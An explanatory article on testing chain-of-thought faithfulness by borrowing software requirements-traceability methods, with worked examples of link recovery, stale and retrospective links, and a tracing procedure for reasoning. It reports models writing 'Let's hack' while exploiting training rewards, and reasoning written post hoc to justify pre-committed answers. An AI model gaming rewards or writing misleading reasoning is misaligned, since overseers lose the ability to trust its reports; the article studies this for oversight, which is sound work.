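# Traceability Checks Between a Model's Plan, Reasoning Steps and Answer as a Test of Faithfulness

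## What does it mean to trace a model's answer back to its reasoning?

A traceability check examines the reasoning a language model writes on the way to an answer. Whoever runs the check splits the text into parts, works out which part should follow from which, and tests whether each connection holds. The idea comes from software engineering, where engineers keep records connecting each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it, so that they notice a requirement nobody built or code nobody asked for. Researchers who study language models worry that the reasoning a model writes may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and a traceability check is one candidate test of faithfulness.

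### Why auditors read a model's reasoning

A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes as its reasoning before or alongside its answer. Some models write one when the prompt asks for step-by-step work, and others because their developers trained them to. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives Google's PaLM as an example of a model prompted to do this and OpenAI's o1 as an example of one trained to do it.

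Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that during reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for a good final answer and does not grade the reasoning directly. Training therefore shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to rewarded answers. The text is under little direct pressure to look respectable, which makes it interesting to an auditor, but training does not reward accurate reporting either.

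The chain of thought also serves as working memory. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it generates a token (a word or a fragment of one). If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites an idealised result that a transformer allowed to write for t(n) steps on an input of length n can simulate any Turing-machine computation of t(n) steps. On hard enough tasks, some of the real computation must therefore go through the text, but the part an auditor cares about may not.

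Reading a model's written reasoning is easier or more informative than the alternatives. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that natural language is far easier to audit than activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it runs. Outside researchers often cannot access the activations of commercial systems. They also learn little from the final answer, since a model can get a test question right either by working it out or by having seen it in training. Reading the reasoning has already helped in some cases. Korbak and colleagues list examples of models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training rewards or manipulating data.

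Researchers disagree about how far to rely on a model's written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that it is an incomplete record but still want it as one safety layer among several. Alona Fyshe concluded in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, that nobody should use chains of thought to ensure safety, or even rely on them to debug performance. Nwadike and colleagues would rather measure and improve faithfulness than assume it in advance, which requires some kind of check. The question has become more pressing because auditors can rely on the working-memory argument only while models need to write out their reasoning. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), what recent frontier models can do without a chain of thought already casts doubt on the future of monitoring, though the paper also reports that training can make the text more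 informative.

### Faithfulness, and three things it is not

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of language systems in general, such as heat maps over the input words, but the definition applies unchanged to a chain of thought.

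A small example helps distinguish faithfulness from related concepts. Suppose a shop sells notebooks at £3 each and takes £10 off any order above £50. If someone asks a model what 20 notebooks cost, the right answer is £50.

*Correctness* concerns whether the steps and the answer are right. Suppose the model works out 20 × 3 as 70, subtracts 10 and answers £60. If it really reached £60 that way, its reasoning is wrong but faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging the faithfulness of individual responses, has its judges apply the same rule. A chain of thought with a false intermediate conclusion can still be faithful if it truthfully represents the flawed reasoning the model actually used.

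*Plausibility* is how convincing the reasoning is to a human reader. If a model gets "£50" from a copy of the question in its training data and then writes out a neat calculation, the reasoning is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a persuasive explanation, and takes it for the model's actual grounds. They also argued that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

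Showing that people make better decisions with a model's explanations doesn't help establish that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it because the better-looking explanations would accompany the right answers, but the highlighting would reflect nothing about how the model decided.

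*Consistency* is agreement between the parts of the text, judged from the text alone. The miscalculation above is consistent, since 70 minus 10 is 60, even though it is incorrect. Cox and colleagues give a real example of text that is consistent but unfaithful. They altered a model's activations to push it towards answering "yes" on whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. The model switched to "yes" and wrote in its reasoning that Messi is a basketball player. Their classification scheme separates whether the premises are true from whether the conclusion follows from them, so a false premise that supports the conclusion fails only on truth. A reader who checked only whether the parts fit together would find no problem, but the researchers knew that their own intervention had changed the answer.

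The Messi text resembles *post-hoc reasoning*, which is written to support an answer already settled by other means. Cox and colleagues use the term "pre-committed answer" for one that the model has fixed before the chain of thought begins. Every statement in such reasoning can be true. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to reason post hoc. The researchers took ordinary chains of thought, for instance on how many swaps it takes to make a string of ones and zeros alternate, and put the correct answer into the prompt along with a request for plausible reasoning to support it. They used the same chains to train the normal comparison model, so the same text can derive an answer or justify one already given, depending on the prompt.

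Reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. A chain of thought can help produce the answer and still omit something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness should be judged by degree. An explanation approximates the model's real process and loses information, so with enough searching one can always find inputs where the two differ. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. They also found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, only a collection of tests, each resting on an assumption about how faithful explanations behave. A traceability check assumes that text reflecting a real computation will be internally consistent.

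### How software engineers trace a requirement

Calls for software to carry traces of its own design go back to the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering. The standard definition comes from Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), who described requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. Engineers follow a requirement forwards to the design, code and tests, and backwards to its source, which may be a customer, a law or a safety analysis. Pinheiro's *Requirements Traceability* quotes the definition in full and treats it as the common one, and *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) still uses nearly the same words.

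The basic unit of traceability is the *trace link*, a recorded or inferred claim that one item implements, uses or follows from another. *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the task of finding these links. Given sets of source items S and target items T, the task is to find the relation R ⊆ S × T that contains the pair (s, t) exactly when s and t stand in a traceability relation. With 20 requirements and 100 functions, there are 2,000 candidate pairs, and most are not links. This helps explain why engineers find the work tedious and often put it off until a certification deadline.

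A *traceability matrix* is a table of trace links. If the notebook shop wrote software for its prices, a three-row matrix might look like this:

| Requirement | Design element | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: the total is unit price times quantity | Price calculator | `order_total()` | 20 items at £3 come to £60 |
| R2: orders above £50 qualify for a discount | Discount rule | `qualifies()` | £60 qualifies, £50 does not |
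| R3: a qualifying order costs £10 less | Discount rule | `apply_discount()` | |

Reading the table from left to right, you can follow each requirement forwards; reading from right to left, you can trace a test or a function back to the reason for having it. The empty cell means that nobody tests R3. A function can also have no requirement behind it, such as one that adds gift wrapping. *SWE-052*, NASA's handbook entry on tracing in both directions, calls such a function an "orphan". The project team then has to decide whether it needs the orphan and, if so, add the missing requirement. Links need not be one to one, as the discount rule in the table shows.

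A full cell in the table shows only that someone assigned a test to a requirement. Pinheiro notes that this link does not guarantee that the test really tests the requirement. To find out which tests would catch a fault in R2, someone has to read the tests.

### From requirements to reasoning

A *reasoning trace* consists of a model's stated plan, intermediate steps and final answer. These parts correspond roughly to the software items as follows.

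| Software | Reasoning trace | Notebook example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Plan item | "Take off the discount if it applies" |
| Code | Step | "60 is above 50, so 60 − 10 = 50" |
| Test result | Final answer | "£50" |

A traceability check works forwards, testing whether some step carries out each plan item, and backwards, testing whether the answer is based on the steps and the steps on the plan or on facts in the question. Alturayeif and colleagues separate creating links from validating them. A check on reasoning usually has to do both, because models seldom record which step serves which plan item.

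The correspondence is loose in places. Requirements normally come from somebody other than the programmer, while the model writes its own plan, which may be bad or written for show. The correspondence is weakest in the bottom row, because a test result is separate evidence about the code, whereas a model's answer is more output from the system being examined. The answer can serve as a test only when it is compared with a known solution, and that comparison tests correctness rather than faithfulness.

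Pinheiro insists that tracing one item to another presupposes some real influence between them: the module exists in its present form partly because of the requirement. In software, an engineer can investigate that influence by inspecting both items, running the test, and then deleting the function to see whether the test fails. A model's plan items and reasoning steps are text, so they can be inspected too. A deeper difference from software is that faithfulness concerns the computation that produced them, which the text may not show.

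*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as paths between the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought, P → C → A. But a model can also go straight from P to A. C may then still look sufficient, because a reader could derive A from it, even though the model never used it. A matrix drawn up from the text would have the same entries in both cases.

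Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much of this influence a reader can recover from the words. For each step *a* after a stretch of text *s*, they estimated how much the step changed the chance that the model would end at the answer it originally gave:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability of reaching that answer when the model continues from *s*, and Q(s, a) is the probability once step *a* is added. Each probability was estimated by having the model finish the text 50 times from each position in the text. In one geometry problem, the model interrupted its reasoning twice to express doubt, first about the problem setup and later about the coordinates of a point. The two remarks read almost alike, but the first left the probability unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

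Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the reasoning steps that influenced the answer. The models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by measurement noise. The text held some of the information about which steps mattered, but much of it was missing. The experiments used small open models, mostly on mathematics, and a step's influence on the answer is only part of faithfulness.

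Software also has this problem to some extent. Pinheiro distinguishes traces that lead to intentions, goals and decisions, which engineers can't simply look up and have to interpret. But an engineer can usually ask the colleague who made the decision. When asked the same question, a model generates more text, which may also be unfaithful.

Research on language models has no standard method called a "traceability check". A closely related framework, *ReFIne* (2025), trains models to open with a roadmap and link their reasoning steps explicitly. *ReFIne* treats the roadmap and links as part of interpretability, meaning that people can follow the argument, and lists faithfulness as a separate requirement. This leaves open whether links a reader can follow are evidence of faithfulness, and what we can learn about how a model produced its answer from whether its reasoning trace passes a traceability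 check.

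## How do trace links in software become wrong while still looking complete?

Any reader would notice the one empty cell in the notebook shop's traceability matrix. A wrong entry is harder to spot because the table still looks complete. How wrong entries get in depends partly on how the links were made. Engineers can record links while they work, which is called *capture*, or someone can work them out later from the finished items, which is called *recovery*.

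### Capturing links during the work

Most capture relies on tools that programmers already use. A team keeps a list of *issues*, meaning bug reports and requests for improvements, in a tracker such as Jira, and stores its code in a version control system such as Git. Each time a programmer saves a batch of changes, called a *commit*, they write a short message describing it. By convention the message includes the issue's identifier, which software can use to link the commit to the issue. *Traceability in the Wild* (Rath, Rendall and colleagues, 2018) cites the Apache Foundation's guidelines as an example of this convention. Programmers sometimes forget to include the identifier, even though adding it takes only seconds.

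*ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) proposes making the link part of the program itself. A tool reads the list of requirements and generates a small named element in the code for each one. A programmer who implements requirement SWR-101 refers to the element `SWR_101`, and whoever writes the test does the same. If the element does not exist, the program will not compile. When the team withdraws a requirement, every reference to it first produces a warning and later, once the tool deletes the element, an error. In an ordinary comment, a misspelt or deleted requirement number can remain for years without causing an error. Schlathölter has built a working version and uses it to develop the tool itself, but offers no experiment comparing it with other methods.

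### Recovering links from the text

Link recovery starts from the finished items. The simplest methods assume that a requirement and the code that implements it use similar words. *Automatic Traceability Maintenance via Machine Learning Classification* (Mills, Escobar-Avila and Haiduc, 2018) describes a common one, the vector space model, and several related methods.

The method turns each item into a list of words and gives every word a weight:

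w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log₂(N / df(t))

tf(t, d) is the number of times the word *t* appears in item *d*, N is the number of items, and df(t) is the number of items that contain *t*. A rare word gets a high weight, and a word that appears in every item gets a weight of zero because it does not help tell the items apart.

Suppose the notebook shop's program has eight functions. The words "order" and "total" each appear in four of them, so their weight is log₂(8/4) = 1. "Price", "discount" and "apply" appear in two, which gives a weight of 2, and "qualify" and "quantity" appear in one, which gives 3. After dropping grammatical endings and any word that appears nowhere in the code, the three requirements and their three functions look like this:

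| Item | Weighted words |
|---|---|
| R1: the total is unit price times quantity | total 1, price 2, quantity 3 |
| R2: orders above £50 qualify for a discount | order 1, qualify 3, discount 2 |
| R3: a qualifying order costs £10 less | order 1, qualify 3 |
| `order_total()` | order 1, total 1, price 2, quantity 3 |
| `qualifies()` | order 1, total 1, qualify 3 |
| `apply_discount()` | total 1, apply 2, discount 2 |

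The method then compares two items by the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The score is 0 when the items have no weighted words in common and 1 when they have the same words in the same proportions. R2 and `qualifies()` share "order" and "qualify", so the top of the fraction is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The bottom is √14 × √11, or about 12.4, which gives a score of 0.81. The full set of scores is:

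| | `order_total()` | `qualifies()` | `apply_discount()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| R2 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| R3 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Finally, someone chooses a threshold, and the tool proposes every pair that scores above it. At 0.5 the tool proposes three links, one for each requirement. The links for R1 and R2 are right, but R3 is wrongly linked to `qualifies()`, which only decides whether an order gets the discount. The correct function, `apply_discount()`, takes the £10 off but scores zero because it shares no words with R3. The wrong link also scores higher than the correct link for R2. Every requirement now has a link, so a tool that only counts linked requirements would report full coverage.

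Researchers measure such a result by its *precision*, the share of proposed links that are right, and its *recall*, the share of true links that the tool proposes. Both are two thirds here. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds a wrong link between R2 and `apply_discount()`, which reduces precision to a half and leaves recall unchanged. The tool would have to accept a score of zero to find the missing link, and it would then propose all nine pairs.

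Accuracy is a poor measure because most pairs are not links. In an example from Mills and colleagues, only two of 100 possible links are valid, so a program that rejects all 100 is 98% accurate but finds neither valid link. Studies therefore usually combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one score. The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), weights them equally. The F2 score, 5PR / (4P + R), gives recall more weight, which suits projects where missing true links is worse than reviewing some false ones.

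### Asking a language model instead

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 replace the similarity score with a question to a language model. Alturayeif and colleagues developed their question by trial and error on a set of aerospace documents. When they asked whether two items were linked, the model labelled almost any relationship as a link. It did better when they asked whether the design element *fulfils* the requirement. Changing this to "directly fulfil" raised precision from 0.38 to 0.49 and left recall at 0.56. With the finished prompt, however, the small model Llama 3.1 8B rejected nearly every pair, apparently because of the word "directly".

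With a refined prompt and a few worked examples, their method beat the vector space model on all four sets of documents they tried:

| Items to link | Vector space model, F2 | Language model, F2 | Language model, precision | Language model, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace requirements and design elements | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Healthcare use cases and test cases | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
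| Healthcare use cases and interaction diagrams | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Healthcare requirements and regulations | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

The gains are large, but about three in five proposed links were wrong in two of the four rows. Alturayeif and colleagues used models from 2024, so current models may well do better.

Linking requirements to code is harder, since code contains few ordinary sentences. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity*, tested eight language models on twelve projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had F1 scores from 0.38 to 0.80 across projects. Other models proposed few false links but missed most of the true ones. On the database project Derby, DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 94% and a recall of 15%. Someone who spot-checked its proposed links would find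 nearly all of them correct, but couldn't tell from the list that 85% of the true links were missing.

### Missing links

Some links are also never recorded. Rath and colleagues examined six open-source projects whose programmers largely followed the practice of putting issue identifiers in commit messages. On average, about 40% of a project's commits had no link. Projects with more commits tended to do worse, so the share across all six combined was higher, at about 48%. In Maven, a tool for building software, 76% of commits lacked a link, compared with 15% in Derby.

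Some of those commits may never have had an issue to link to, like the orphan functions that NASA's handbook describes. Counting empty cells cannot distinguish these commits from ones whose programmers forgot to add the link.

A programmer can also try to record a link and fail. The message for one fix to the programming language Groovy started with "GROVY-5082", missing an O, so software that matches identifiers found no such issue and made no link. A person could easily have worked out the connection, because the message resembled the bug report and the programmer responsible for resolving the issue saved the change on the day the issue closed.

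Rath and colleagues trained a program to use clues like these, but its links could be either mostly correct or nearly complete, not both. When it suggested issues for a programmer to choose from, it included the right one 96% of the time, but only a third of its suggestions were right. When it added links without supervision, more than 89% of those links were correct in every project, but it found only half of the links it should have found.

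Missing links are hardest to see when an issue already has one. Fixing an issue often takes several commits, and the programmer may put the issue's identifier on only one of them. Software engineers call the others "phantoms". The issue counts as covered because it has a link, but an engineer who follows that link to find everything that changed will see only part of the work.

### Stale links

Other links are right when someone makes them and become wrong later. Mills and colleagues describe how, as a project develops, engineers delete some items, add others without linking them, and change existing ones until the old links no longer hold. Deleting an item at least leaves a reference to something that isn't there, but editing one leaves both ends in place, so the link still looks complete.

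Schlathölter gives an example from a car's sensor software. Requirement SWR-101 originally read "Validate sensor range on input", and the programmer wrote code to do that. Someone later changed the requirement to cover the sensor's unit as well as its range. The code still refers to `SWR_101`, which still exists, so the program compiles without errors, but nobody has checked whether the code deals with units.

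A tool can detect this by comparing dates. In the example, the requirement changed on 18 February 2026, but the code that refers to it last changed on 29 January. The tool flags the link for review, and engineers call such a link *suspect*. The tool can also flag a link when the code has changed and the requirement hasn't. Because it compares only dates, correcting a spelling mistake in the requirement would raise the same flag as adding a new duty, and someone has to read both the requirement and the code to find out which happened.

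Mäder and Gotel tried to update the links as well as flag them, working with UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. According to *A CMMI-based approach for medical software project life cycle study*, their method captures the changes an engineer makes in a diagramming tool and analyses them to update the links between requirements, analysis and design. Schlathölter describes the updates as rule-based and notes that the method still depends on constant monitoring and human verification.

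Mills and colleagues instead trained a program on a project's existing links so that it can recheck any pair of items after a change. It uses 131 features of each pair, most of them related to how well one item's text works as a search query for the other. On eleven datasets from six software systems, it had better precision and recall than seven text-similarity methods. The approach assumes that the existing links are good examples, so if many of them are already stale, the program will learn from incorrect links.

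Schlathölter concludes that stale links actively harm developers by misleading them, citing an experiment by Mäder and Egyed in which developers with maintained links did maintenance work faster and more correctly. The conclusion seems plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly, because it showed that good links help, not that bad links are worse than none.

### Superficial links

The shop's link between R3 and `qualifies()` was wrong from the start. The tool linked the two items because they shared words. Zou and colleagues measured how well vocabulary separates true links from false ones in 99 projects. For each pair of items, they divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both items. They then compared the average for true links with the average for randomly chosen unlinked pairs.

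Shared words distinguished true links from false ones much better for some kinds of items than for others. For tests and the code they test, the share of common words was nearly ten times as high in true links as in false ones. For requirements and code, it was just under twice as high. A language model that relied on the text alone also did worse on requirements and code, with an average F1 score of 0.38, against 0.56 for tests and code. In two of the 99 projects, true links had fewer words in common than false ones. Zou and colleagues suspect that one of these projects had very tightly connected code and that programmers on the other wrote commit messages too short to be informative.

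Relying on shared vocabulary can miss true links and create false ones. In iTrust, a medical records system, a requirement about logging in has a true link to a file called `EmailUtil.java`. Their texts have little in common, because email appears only once in the requirement, as a minor step, and the file is full of database commands. Alturayeif and colleagues report a false link from the aerospace documents. One requirement was for a component to place data in a ring buffer, a fixed-size store that wraps round when it reaches the end. A design note covered how to tell when a ring buffer is full or empty. A language model concluded that the note fulfilled the requirement, although the two had no direct connection beyond the subject.

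The way people write requirements also affects whether a tool can find the links. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, marked 28 kinds of writing defect in 189 descriptions of what users do with a system and ran five link recovery methods on them. Some defects made recovery worse, such as sentences that did not begin with a noun phrase. Others improved it, such as including implementation details, which textbooks discourage. Those details presumably helped because they bring the requirement's wording closer to the code's. A high score can therefore reflect how closely the requirement's author described the program, as well as whether the program meets the requirement.

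One remedy is to use evidence other than words, such as which code files import, extend or call one another. If a file clearly implements a requirement, a file it depends on may well be part of the implementation too, even if the second file's text looks unrelated. When Zou and colleagues gave this information to a recovery program, its F1 score on iTrust rose from 0.54 to 0.71. They also gave it to Gemini 2.5 Pro along with two other aids, and the model's average F1 score was 8.84% above the best earlier method's. One of those aids was user feedback on whether particular pairs were links, so information from the code may not account for all of the gain.

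Capture can also produce superficial links. In Schlathölter's method, a programmer could refer to `SWR_101` from a function that doesn't check the sensor's range. The identifier is valid, the program compiles and the coverage report lists the requirement as implemented. Schlathölter acknowledges that the approach guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness".

### What happens when people check the proposals

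In safety-critical projects, a human analyst *vets* the links a tool proposes, confirming the right ones, rejecting the wrong ones and adding any that the tool missed. Cuddeback (2010) studied analysts doing this work in *Automated Requirements Traceability*. Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues later studied it for 12 months in *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, using three tracing processes at two sites.

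Research by Alex Dekhtyar, Jane Huffman Hayes and their collaborators found that when analysts reviewed a tool's list of proposed links, they always changed it, and often made it worse by removing correct links and adding incorrect ones.

The shop's matrix helps explain why the job is difficult. An analyst would have to reject the link between R3 and `qualifies()`, even though the texts overlap and the score is 0.95, and then find `apply_discount()`, which the tool did not propose for R3. Reading the list carefully helps the analyst reject the wrong link but hardly helps them find the missing one.

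These findings also limit what a project can learn from a recovery tool's scores. Precision and recall measure the list of links the analyst receives, but the project relies on the list the analyst hands back, which may be better or worse. Once the analyst has signed it, a reader of the matrix can't tell which errors the review removed and which it introduced.

### Links made for the record

Even when every function in a traceability matrix implements the requirement beside it, the matrix can mislead readers who take it as an account of how the work was done. Schlathölter writes that teams in regulated industries typically spend weeks preparing for audits, reconstructing by hand the links they should have been keeping. These *retrospective* links can describe the finished product correctly while giving the false impression that engineers started from the requirements and worked forwards.

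Whether it matters that a trace link was made retrospectively depends on what the reader wants from the matrix. Researchers writing for Dagstuhl, the German computer science centre, give two reasons why safety guidelines require traceability. It is an indirect sign that the team followed good practice, and the links help to show more directly that the team explored particular hazards, identified faults and dealt with them in the delivered product. An accurate retrospective link can still help an assessor find the code that deals with a hazard, but it is very weak evidence of good practice, because a team could have worked carelessly for two years and made the link last week.

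The traceability information that regulators receive is often inadequate even as a description of the product. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) evaluated this information in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration. They concluded that it is often weak and casts doubt on a product instead of inspiring confidence. The Dagstuhl researchers describe a similar analysis, which compared projects' development records with official guidelines for cars, aircraft, medical devices and space systems. All the projects had at least tried to comply, but the analysis found serious deficiencies.

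These studies show that having to satisfy a regulator does not ensure good links. They provide less evidence about retrospective links, because a reviewer of the finished documents cannot tell whether the team made an accurate link during the work or just before the deadline.

Version histories can help because they record when each change happened, but the dates need interpreting. Rath and colleagues found many commits linked to issues that had already closed. One improvement to Derby closed on 20 March 2014, and a commit for it arrived on 4 April. In Groovy, 2,648 linked commits came after their issues had closed, half of them within about five hours. In Maven the gap was a constant five or six hours for years, which looks more like a mismatch between two computers' clocks than a habit of the programmers. Some recovery tools treat any commit made outside an issue's open period as probably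 unrelated, which would discard many of these genuine links.

### The case for faking it

In *A rational design process*, Parnas and Clements (1986) recommended producing a record that differs from what happened, though this may sound dishonest. They began with an ideal that many software engineers share, of deriving a program from its requirements much as a mathematician derives a theorem from axioms. They thought that no project had ever worked like this and that probably none ever would.

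They gave seven reasons. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers discover many of the important details only while building, and then have to backtrack, saving as much finished work as they can. Even when all the facts are available, there are too many for anyone to keep in mind. Circumstances outside the project change. People make mistakes. Designers arrive with favourite ideas that have nothing to do with the requirements. Managers encourage them to save money by reusing software written for another purpose.

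Parnas and Clements advised teams to follow the ideal process as far as they could, and to write the documents that the full process would have produced. When a later change makes a design document wrong, the team should rewrite that document and all those after it "to look as if the change had been the original design".

Some of Parnas and Clements's reasons concern the people doing the work. An ideal process guides designers on what to do next, and trying to follow it brings the design closer to a rational one. If all of an organisation's projects follow the same process, people can move between projects more easily, managers can measure progress against the process, and outsiders can review the work. Other reasons concern later readers, such as maintainers, who want to understand a program rather than relive its discovery. Parnas and Clements compared this with mathematics, where the published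 proof is usually much tidier than the first one found, and readers don't mind because they care whether the theorem is true.

They cited as evidence a requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software, produced some years earlier to demonstrate their approach. Testers were still using it to choose tests, and engineers to plan changes. This is a single success reported by the method's advocates, but it shows that an idealised document can remain useful long after the software goes into service.

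They wanted teams to use the documents to design, and to treat no decision as made until it was written down, rather than assemble a matrix the week before an audit. They disliked documentation that programmers write as an afterthought because somebody requires it. They also wanted the documents to include every alternative the designers considered and rejected, with the reasons, which preserves some of the real history in the tidy version.

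A record can therefore be useful for checking a product even if it is wrong about how the product came to be. Suppose the shop's programmers copied the code for a £10 discount from another shop and added requirement R3 afterwards. A tester can still use R3 to check that the program takes off £10. But someone who wants to know why the discount is £10 will follow the link from the code to R3 and get the wrong answer. An auditor who reads a model's chain of thought to learn how it reached its answer can be misled in the same way.

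### Which checks catch which failures

| Failure | What it looks like | Check that finds it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing link | A requirement without code, or a commit without an issue | Counting items that have no link, then looking for clues in the text, dates and people involved | Matching identifiers, if the programmer misspelt one |
| Partly missing link | An issue with a link to one of the several commits that fixed it | Looking for other commits to the same files at about the same time | Counting items that have no link |
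| Stale link | Both ends exist, but one has changed since anyone compared them | Comparing the dates of the latest changes, then reading both ends | Compiling the program, because the identifier still exists |
| Superficial link | Shared words or a valid identifier, but the code does not do what the requirement asks | Reading the code against the requirement, or testing what the code does | Text similarity, compiling the program, and counting items that have no link |
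| Retrospective link | An accurate link that someone made after the work was finished | Comparing the dates in the version history, if the team kept one | Reading or testing the finished product, however carefully |

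## How is a traceability check run on a chain of thought?

Whoever checks a chain of thought usually has to recover the links from the finished text and then test them. Published methods each cover part of this work. Together they give a procedure with five stages:

1. Split the trace into plan items, steps and an answer, and number the facts in the question.
2. Propose links. For each step, list the plan item it serves and the facts and earlier steps it draws on. Do the same for the answer.
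3. Label each link. A step *carries out* a plan item, a step or answer *uses* a fact or an earlier step, a new plan item *revises* an old one, and a statement *contradicts* an earlier one.
4. Test each link and strike out those that fail.
5. Report how much of the plan the steps carry out, how many steps lack support, and whether the answer follows from the last valid step.

Suppose twelve crates hold 8 bottles each (fact Q1), 10 bottles are broken (Q2), and the rest sell at £3 each (Q3). Someone asks a model how much the bottles will bring in. The model plans to find the total (P1), subtract the broken bottles (P2) and multiply by the price (P3), and then writes:

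| Item | Text | Carries out | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 12 × 8 = 96 | P1 | Q1 |
| S2 | 96 − 10 = 86 | P2 | S1, Q2 |
| S3 | 86 × 3 = 258 | P3 | S2, Q3 |
| Answer | £258 | | S3 |

*Coverage* is the share of plan items that have at least one valid link to a later step. If P is the set of plan items, then

C = |{p ∈ P : a later step carries out p}| / |P|

A step is unsupported if it does not follow from the facts and earlier steps it uses. If S is the set of steps, the share of unsupported steps is

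U = |{s ∈ S : s does not follow from what it uses}| / |S|

Here C = 3/3, U = 0/3 and the answer follows from S3, so the trace passes.

Now suppose the model skips P2. It writes 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 × 3 = 288, then answers £258. Coverage falls to 2/3. U is still zero because both calculations are right, but the last valid step gives 288, so the answer is unsupported. Someone who marked only the answer would miss this, since £258 is correct. A *silent correction* is a correct answer given despite an error in the steps that the model never acknowledges.

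Because £258 is the right answer, it follows from the question whatever the steps contain. By redoing the sum, a checker can connect any correct answer to the text. The checker must therefore test whether an item follows *directly* from the items linked to it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) defines a step's support this way, as a smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, the step is "locally derivable". One operation is a sensible limit in arithmetic, but it is less clear how large an inference in a legal or medical argument can be and still count as direct.

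Coverage looks for a matching step anywhere later in the trace, which avoids two problems with comparing the plan and the steps position by position. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a position-by-position formula for agents, which are models that act in an environment as well as write. With T actions a₁, a₂, … and M plan items p₁, p₂, …, adherence is the share of the first min(T, M) positions at which aⱼ = pⱼ. If the model began the bottle problem by restating the question, every later step would move down one place and adherence would fall from 100% to zero. If it stopped after S1, adherence would be 100%, because only one position would count.

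### Splitting the trace

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) treat each sentence as one item, but split it when its clauses do different jobs. If a model gives a value for x and adds in the same sentence that it should double-check, the value is one item and the intention to check is another. They use a language model to split the text and label each item with a role, such as planning, reasoning or reflection.

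A method that takes less computation is to cut the text at words such as "Therefore" and "However", as *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does. For one small reasoning model's chains of thought on science questions, its cuts agreed with GPT-5 Mini's 91.5% of the time. The method also merges fragments shorter than 100 characters, which would put all three bottle calculations into one step. The check would then have to find the missing subtraction inside that step instead of detecting a missing step.

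The checker also needs the full text of the reasoning, which some commercial models don't return. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only summaries, and GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning at its default settings. If a summary omits the subtraction, the checker can't tell whether the model skipped that step or the summary left it out.

### Finding and labelling the links

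Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, attach an explicit list of premises to every step. The premises Pᵢ of a step sᵢ are earlier steps that satisfy two conditions:

V(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, and V(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ

V is 1 if someone could verify the step from those premises alone, and 0 otherwise. The list must therefore include every premise the step needs and no others. In the bottle trace, S3 has S2 as a premise but not S1, because S2 already contains everything S3 needs from S1.

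A language model can identify the links. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts a model to list what each step uses, include only direct dependencies, and give each link a confidence between 0 and 1. The model is told to leave out any link it would rate below 0.3.

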